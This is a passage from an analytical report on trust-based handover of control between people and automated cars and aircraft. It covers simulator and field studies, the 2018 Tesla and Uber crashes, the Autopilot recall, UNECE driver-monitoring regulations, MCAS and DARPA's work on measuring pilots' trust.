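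The link between trust and the takeover itself is less firm. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research in which higher trust was associated with longer takeover times and with drivers failing to act at all. In its own experiment, a hidden person in the back seat operated a car that seemed to drive itself. After a couple of hours of driving, most participants let the car swerve around a sudden hazard without intervening. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they gave no trust questionnaire. Participants may have had too little time to react, or may have seen that the car was already avoiding the hazard. OPTIMo makes the same inference when it counts a time window without an intervention as evidence of trust.

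Better information can raise drivers' trust and also delay their takeover. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, drivers on a simulated 70 mph highway met stopped vehicles while doing another task. When spoken messages gave the car's status and a recommended action, drivers reported more awareness and more trust than without them, and they looked at the road less. They took control 85 metres from the stopped vehicle, compared with 130 metres when the messages gave less information. Stopping from 70 mph requires a deceleration of about 5.8 m/s² over 85 metres, compared with 3.8 m/s² over 130 metres. Taking over later may be reasonable for a driver who knows exactly what lies ahead, but it leaves less margin if the message is wrong.

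Reported trust can also stay the same when behaviour changes. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, drivers who had to ask the car's assistant for information complied with fewer takeover requests when the assistant was accurate 67% of the time than when it was always accurate, but their stated trust did not change. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers’ Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, recorded both ratings and behaviour from 42 people, but they watched videos of takeovers, so their trust can't be compared with how well they drove.

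High trust predicts less monitoring and probably later takeovers. It is unclear whether it also predicts worse takeovers, because how early a driver takes over doesn't determine how smoothly they do it. Most of these comparisons are also correlational, and people who trust automation may differ from sceptics in other ways, such as how cautiously they drive.

### Handing back control when trust falls

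Suppose the gravel car returns the steering when estimated trust drops below 0.5, and two passengers are now at 0.45. The first has been at 0.45 all lap and has watched every bend with a thumb near the stick. The second was at 0.9 and reading until the car cut a corner. Both get the steering back, but only the first is ready to steer. A passenger whose trust has just collapsed is likely to be badly prepared, because that trust was high until a moment ago.

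A fall in trust also comes too late to serve as a warning because it follows the error, whereas the drivers in the simulator were warned before they reached the crash. With the fitted numbers for Xu's sample participant, the cautious mode came on 12 seconds after the program lost the road, and a car doing 20 km/h covers 67 metres in that time. If the rule handed over the steering at that point and the passenger took ten seconds to start correcting, as Merat's drivers did, the car would go another 56 metres with almost no steering.

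OPTIMo's estimate of the passenger's trust falls even if they aren't looking, so they may not know that anything has gone wrong. A passenger busy with a radio call could still trust the car at 0.9 when the estimate is 0.45, and would first learn of the problem when the car hands back control.

Trust can fall even when the robot makes no error. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 participants reported average trust of 5.72 in a low-risk drive and 3.77 in a high-risk one. On the gravel loop, a rule that divided control according to such ratings might return the steering to the passenger on the land bridge or beside the ditch, even if the car was steering as well as before. Some of Xu's participants took over just before the ditch, but they chose the moment and were presumably ready for it. An imposed handover there could catch a passenger off guard.

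The handover then affects the trust estimate. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) found that takeovers and malfunctions both lowered trust temporarily, and that trust recovered as the automation kept working without errors. A rule that hands over control because trust is low may therefore lower it further, which is another way lock-out can happen. Kraus also found that telling people about the system beforehand prevented the drop in trust, so the same malfunction could trigger a handover for a passenger who had skipped the briefing but not for one who had listened to it.

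The better question after an error is whether the passenger, at this moment, would drive better than the damaged car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger's chance of leaving the road on the next bend, $t$ seconds after a warning, is

$$h(t) = 0.05 + 0.35\,e^{-t/10}$$

The passenger's risk of failing on a bend starts at 40% and falls towards 5% as they get ready. If the faulty car fails on 10% of bends, it should warn the passenger at once but keep steering until the two risks are equal, after about 19 seconds. If it fails on 30%, it should hand over after about 3 seconds. If it fails on half, it should hand over immediately, because even an unprepared passenger is safer.

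Trust still helps estimate how unprepared the passenger is. If the passenger has been sceptical and watchful, the 0.35 might be only 0.10, and the car with the 10% failure rate could hand over after 7 seconds instead of 19. High trust before the error would then call for a slower handover, whereas a threshold rule uses only the trust left afterwards.

### Ways of returning control

The most direct remedy is to warn the driver earlier. Some reviewers that Zhang and colleagues discuss consider less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and others consider ten seconds adequate. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds and 1.3 kilometres in the 40 seconds that Merat's drivers needed to settle, so it would have to detect the problem that far ahead. Sensors may not reach that far, but a map can mark the end of a suitable road well in advance. The gravel car's own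 confidence, a signal like the one Roehr and Shi used for their rover, could drop before an error, while the passenger's trust normally drops afterwards. Earlier warnings also mean more false alarms, which may lead people to respond to fewer warnings.

Gradual transfer helps most with the last step, steadying the car. Starting the transfer at the warning can make things worse, because the car then steers too little for a bend while the passenger is still idle. The car should keep its full share of the steering until the passenger starts to steer, then give it up gradually. During the burst of overcorrection that Merat and colleagues saw, a car that still had 60% of the steering and was holding straight would reduce a mistaken 10-degree jerk to 4 degrees. This works only while the car can still steer sensibly, so it doesn't help if mud covers the camera.

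The car could also hand over supervision first and steering later. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied this with 32 participants and 16 more for comparison. When the car reaches a limit, it keeps driving while the driver monitors it, either by eye alone or with hands on the wheel as well. This gives the driver time to understand the scene before having to act. The arrangement suits situations the car may or may not be able to handle, such as approaching roadworks, better than those where it has already failed.

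A readiness check would delay the transfer until the passenger passes a test. The easiest test is whether they are looking at the road, but that covers only the second step. When the automation switched off because drivers were inattentive, they took around 15 to 20 seconds to turn their attention back to the road, and their steering settled about 20 seconds after that. People also learn to pass a gaze check. By the third switch-off, about half of Merat's drivers had learned to keep the automation on by facing the road. Facing the road doesn't prove that someone is thinking about it, just as filling in the log didn't prove attention in Bainbridge's example.

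A stricter check would ask the passenger to steer along while the car is still in control, and hand over control once their steering has matched the car's for several seconds. But if the car has lost track of the road, a passenger who steers correctly will disagree with it. The check would then refuse control to the person who most needs it, so a deliberate press of the button should override the check.

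Manual practice helps operators maintain their skills between emergencies. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible, and the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues found a benefit from a single ten-minute period. But drivers also need time to settle each time they take over. If this takes 35 to 40 seconds, they are unsettled for about two-thirds of a one-minute turn, but only about 7% of a ten-minute turn. Fewer, longer turns on easy stretches therefore look better than the one minute in every seven that Merat's drivers had, which the researchers themselves call impractical. Bainbridge warned that using fake failures for practice would make operators stop trusting the system.

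The last resort is for the machine to stop without the human. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and automatic stabilisation for failures too fast for anyone to handle. If neither is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Stopping is easy for the gravel car, which needs less than 8 metres to brake gently from 20 km/h at 2 m/s². It is impossible for an aircraft in flight and harder for a car on a motorway, which needs about 185 metres to stop from 120 km/h at 3 m/s². The car would also have to reach the hard shoulder first to avoid becoming an obstacle.

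The gravel car could sensibly respond to a sudden fall in trust by slowing down and warning the passenger while it keeps steering. It could begin the fade when the passenger starts steering, and stop if nobody has responded by the time it runs out of visible road. The passenger could take over the steering at any point by pressing the button.

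## Field trials and systems in public use

Xu tested the cautious mode, previously tried in a simulator, with 12 people riding in a real car. Cars and aircraft already in service take control from people or hand it back, but the ones described below do so because the person has looked away or a sensor indicates danger, not because of inferred trust. In air combat research, researchers have measured test pilots' trust in flight, though mainly to correct that trust rather than to divide control between the pilot and the automation.

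### The cautious mode on the gravel loop

The 12 riders came from the 46 people in the simulated-drone study and were the only ones who could meet the Canadian Space Agency's schedule and security rules. All worked in robotics. Each did a practice lap of the one-kilometre gravel loop with the ordinary learning robot, then two more laps in random order, one with the same robot and one with a version that also had the mild cautious mode.

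Riders sat in the passenger seat with the gamepad from the drone study, and a sound every five seconds prompted them to report any change in trust. Two extra buttons changed the speed by 1 km/h at a time, up to 20 km/h. Xu asked them to get around the course quickly while staying comfortable, and to let the robot steer where they thought it could.

On average, riders finished sooner with the cautious version, trusted it more and rated it as more collaborative. They steered by hand about as often with either robot. None of the differences was significant. Xu also ranked the two robots for each rider, once on time and manual steering combined (p = 0.564) and once on the two ratings combined (p = 0.248). If there were no ties, these p-values imply that the cautious version came first for seven of the 12 riders on performance and for eight on ratings. Tossing a coin for each rider would give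 a split at least as uneven as eight to four about 39% of the time. A convincing split would have been at least ten to two.

Xu counts the trial as further support for the cautious mode because the averages mostly point the same way as in the drone study, but this support is weak, particularly for completion time. Riders chose the speed themselves, so lap time depended on how fast they dared to go as well as how well the robot drove. A lap takes three minutes at 20 km/h and 15 minutes at 4 km/h. If riders grew bolder with each lap, whichever robot they rode second would look faster, and with 12 riders, a random order could easily put one robot second more often than the other.

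Moving from a screen to a real car probably changed riders' behaviour more than the cautious mode did. The physical risk made them cautious, and most stayed below 20 km/h even after being encouraged to speed up. Xu thinks riders steered by hand equally often with both robots because the route had frequent narrow stretches, trees and buildings. If people take over at every narrow place whatever the robot does, a mode that responds to lost trust can do little to reduce manual steering.

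The trust model also did worse. Xu reused the personal OPTIMo models from the drone study because there was no time to train new ones:

| | Simulated drone | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting trust ratings (0-to-1 scale) | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Interventions predicted correctly | 73% | 69% |
| Trust-button presses predicted correctly | 58% | 50% |

Xu suspects that the same caution explains the larger error. Lap length may also have contributed, since drone sessions lasted a minute or two and a lap at 6 km/h takes ten minutes. With the values fitted to Xu's sample participant, steady good driving would raise estimated trust from 0.5 to the maximum in about four minutes, unless the rider's actions pulled it down.

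The speed buttons may have added to the error. In preliminary tests, people had slowed the car after abrupt movements and sped it up once they had trained it, so Xu made the program count each speed change as a report of lost or gained trust. But a rider might slow down for a land bridge just because it is narrow. The program would record this as lost trust, and the cautious mode could then cut the speed by another fifth. The drone models had not been trained on such presses, because participants could not change the drone's speed.

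One rider was so busy with the trust buttons that, in the rider's words, "it dawned on me pretty late that I was not actually in control". Even then the rider felt unusually comfortable, which Xu reports as a sign of the approach's promise. The episode is also a warning, because the rider kept sending the program trust reports without knowing whether they were steering.

### Two crashes in March 2018

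Most assisted cars on public roads leave the driver responsible and check whether the driver is paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes, five days apart, that show how this can fail.

In Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X was driving on Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. Where an exit lane splits from the motorway, the car steered into the space between the lanes, sped up and hit a concrete barrier whose crash cushion was already damaged. The driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and that he had relied too much on Autopilot. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

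The car monitored the driver through the force of his hands on the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor substitute for measuring attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. An estimate like OPTIMo's might have been worse, because his failure to intervene would have counted as a sign of trust. Under a rule that gives a trusted car more control, that estimate would not have prompted the car to return the steering to him.

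The other crash, in Tempe, Arizona, involved a self-driving car that Uber was testing. The car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Its sensors had first registered her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Once it recognised an emergency, it delayed hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone.

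At 70 km/h, a car travels about 109 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to respond, the average in the review by Zhang and colleagues, and then braked at 6 m/s² would have stopped in about 84 metres. A warning could therefore have worked if the software had given it when it first detected something. But software that warned that early would also have had to warn about many harmless objects, and the operator might have learned to ignore the warnings.

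The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. The company could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. The car based its decision only on its assessment of the hazard, and did not check whether the operator was ready to step in if that assessment was wrong.

### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, analysed Autopilot crashes and how drivers used the system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 after discussions with the agency. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, by AutoInformed's count. Tesla accepted that the controls on the steering feature, Autosteer, might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

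The remedy was a software update that kept Autosteer available but aimed to make drivers supervise it properly. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and extra checks when drivers switch it on or use it away from motorway-type roads. The recall also provided for suspending Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

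In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation, concluding that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. At the same time, it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

There were reasons to doubt Tesla's Autopilot update. NHTSA listed 20 crashes in vehicles that already had it. The agency's test centre also covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update, and could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024) reports that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who trust the car too much have the least reason to choose the stricter setting.

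The 20 crashes don't show whether the update made driving safer or more dangerous, because that would require knowing how far people drove with it and how often they had crashed before. Five of them bear directly on the division of control, because NHTSA's preliminary analysis found that the driver had inadvertently overridden the steering by moving the wheel, which cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on.

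The driver may not have intended this handover. If a driver nudges the wheel while reaching for a drink, the car keeps its speed, which feels like normal operation, but nobody is steering. The car correctly treats the nudge as an override but wrongly treats it as a decision to take over. Returning the steering to the car when the driver lets go, as the gravel car did, would avoid this, but the car could then resume steering when the driver had meant to switch it off.

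### How long a driver may look away

The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries outside the US adopt. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and control their speed but still need a driver to supervise. These systems are at Level 2 of the carmakers' scale. The original version requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. Above 10 km/h, the latest times for each step, counted from the start of the lapse, work out as follows:

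| Lapse | First request | Stronger request | Order to take control | Car starts bringing itself to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s |
| Hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | Not specified | 25 s |
| Hands off, with the system confirming that the eyes are on the road | 10 s | 20 s | Not specified | 30 s |

Manufacturers may act sooner or skip steps. At 120 km/h, a car can travel 167 metres (5 seconds) before it has to tell the driver to look up and 600 metres (18 seconds) before it has to start a safe stop. The second interval is long compared with the five- and seven-second warnings in the simulator studies. The regulation holds the driver responsible throughout, so it doesn't rely on the car to handle everything in the meantime.

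Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again, if that is long enough for the situation. Without a further check, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without triggering a request. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short lapses, for example by requiring a longer look before the system counts the driver as attentive again.

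It also includes a deliberate lock-out. If the driver is inattentive long enough to trigger more than one emergency stop, the system must stay unavailable at least until the car is next started. Unlike the lock-outs in the trust loops, this one has a definite end and doesn't require the driver's opinion of the car to change.

Several other requirements address problems from the stability analysis. Manufacturers must prevent rapid switching between active and standby modes, but the regulation doesn't specify how. After a failure, the system must withdraw its help gradually if that is safe. A driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

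UNECE treats trust as a hazard. Its introduction to Regulation 171 explains that the better a system works, the more drivers are likely to trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. A rule that matched autonomy to trust would give the car more control when a driver relaxed and let go of the wheel. Under Regulation 171, the same behaviour leads to warnings and finally to losing the system for the rest of the drive. This makes sense for a car that can't manage alone, since the driver's trust doesn't make it more capable.

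### Hands off, eyes on

UNECE has since loosened the rules on keeping hands on the wheel. A first series of amendments to Regulation 171 became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). A second followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes the draft of the second series, which a UNECE working party endorsed in January 2026. It would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but would have to keep them on the wheel on other roads, including city streets.

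This makes the driver's gaze the main safeguard on motorways. ETSC objects that eye tracking can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in its original text that such systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess mental disengagement. Some of Merat's drivers had already exploited this limitation in the simulator.

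GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that some governments also had doubts. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions of the rules had been safe enough. Norway's representative raised a similar question and worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would make assisted cars too similar to self-driving ones. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. This explains why the rules changed so often, but it doesn't provide the safety evidence that China's representative requested.

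According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a further proposal would extend the first series by letting cars withhold the hands-on request on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The working party submitted an amended version for a vote in November 2026.

Two separate rules approved in 2026 cover systems that only warn the driver, one for drowsiness and the other for prolonged distraction. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports a vote of 35 to none for the distraction rule. These systems don't transfer control, so a false alarm annoys the driver but doesn't put an unprepared person in charge of the car.

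### Cars that allow the driver to stop watching

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives by itself in limited conditions and lets the driver stop supervising. The handover problem found in the simulator studies therefore applies to this system.

As first adopted in 2020, the regulation generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself, though the car can act sooner in a severe failure. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at the original speed limit of 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the maximum allowed by a later amendment. The request depends on the system's limits and faults, and the driver's response determines what happens next. The regulation doesn't require the car to estimate how much the driver trusts it.

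The rule's ten seconds are comfortably longer than the average takeover time in the studies, but Merat's drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. If the driver doesn't respond, the rule requires the car to stop. It is harder to write a rule for a driver who takes the wheel within two seconds and steers badly for the next thirty, because the car has already legally handed over control.

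In June 2026, a UNECE forum of regulators approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UNECE has been adjusting other regulations, including Regulation 157, to fit these rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). When a car can deal with every situation it will meet, nobody has to be ready to take over. That removes the handover problem, but only on the roads and in the conditions where the car has this ability.

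### Aircraft that overrule the pilot

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it could still pull up, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then gives control back to the pilot. It does this whether the pilot has fainted from the acceleration of a hard turn, become disoriented or been looking at something else.

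Only a predicted hazard triggers Auto GCAS. It works like the hard limit that would keep the gravel car's wheels away from the ditch, but it waits until the last moment to act. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened early would get in their way and might lead them to switch it off. Auto GCAS's designers therefore gave a high priority to not interfering. Pilots' trust affects whether the system stays on, but not when it acts.

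An automatic override can act wrongly when the measurement that triggers it is faulty. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

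On the Lion Air flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with switches on the control wheel, and each time it pushed the nose down again a few seconds after he stopped. Under the rule for weighing a swerve as evidence of an unseen danger, those repeated commands should have counted strongly against MCAS, but it had no way to use such evidence. As an invented example, suppose a sensor fails once in 10,000 flights and a real stall warning is also needed once in 10,000, so the two are equally likely when MCAS first acts. Suppose also that pilots repeatedly fight a correct stall warning in 1% of cases and a false one in 90%. If a pilot does so, the chance that the sensor is wrong rises from 50% to about 99%.

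Boeing's redesign of MCAS compares two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much, which makes a false reading less likely to reach the controls. It also lets MCAS act only once for each event and limits its force so that the pilot can always counter it by pulling on the control column. The redesign does not estimate the pilot's trust or skill.

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to study how far pilots trust artificial intelligence in close air combat, and the programme measured that trust in real aircraft. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes the idea behind it, in which a fighter pilot works more like a team captain alongside increasingly capable drones. A pilot who had to watch every turn the software made would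 have no time to lead the team.

A group at the University of Iowa flew pilots in jets to find out whether they trusted the autonomy or took over from it. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland and Schnell checked three possible signs of trust, all available in real time during flight, against traditional questionnaires: how often the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload.

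The combination addresses a weakness in OPTIMo, for which a pilot too busy to intervene looks like one who trusts the program. When a pilot rarely checks the program, trust is a reasonable explanation if the workload is low, but a pilot with a high workload may have no attention to spare. The measures could still fail to distinguish trust from boredom, and a pilot who disengages the program may have had a better plan rather than a low opinion of it.

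The readings also don't show whether the trust is deserved. Suppose two pilots each spend a tenth of their time checking a program, and the first pilot's program loses one practice fight in 20 while the second's loses one in two. Their readings would be identical, although the second pilot should be far more worried. Highland and Schnell acknowledge that their measure doesn't yet separate appropriate trust from over-trust and under-trust.

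SoarTech, a company that led part of the first phase, planned to close this gap by also recording the AI's state. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the company modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and their physiological data. It next planned to compare that trust with the AI's abilities and adjust the pilot's trust to match, perhaps through visual or audio signals. A trust-based allocation rule would instead adjust the machine's share of the work.

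A later study funded by DARPA, Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, used a similar approach based on attention. Participants did other combat-related tasks during the manoeuvres, with and without a system meant to calibrate their attention. With the system, they performed the tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better performance and lower workload are useful regardless of trust, but the rise in trust is an improvement only if pilots had trusted the aircraft too little before. For a pilot who already trusted it too much, the same rise would be a step towards the kind of reliance that the NTSB found in Mountain View.
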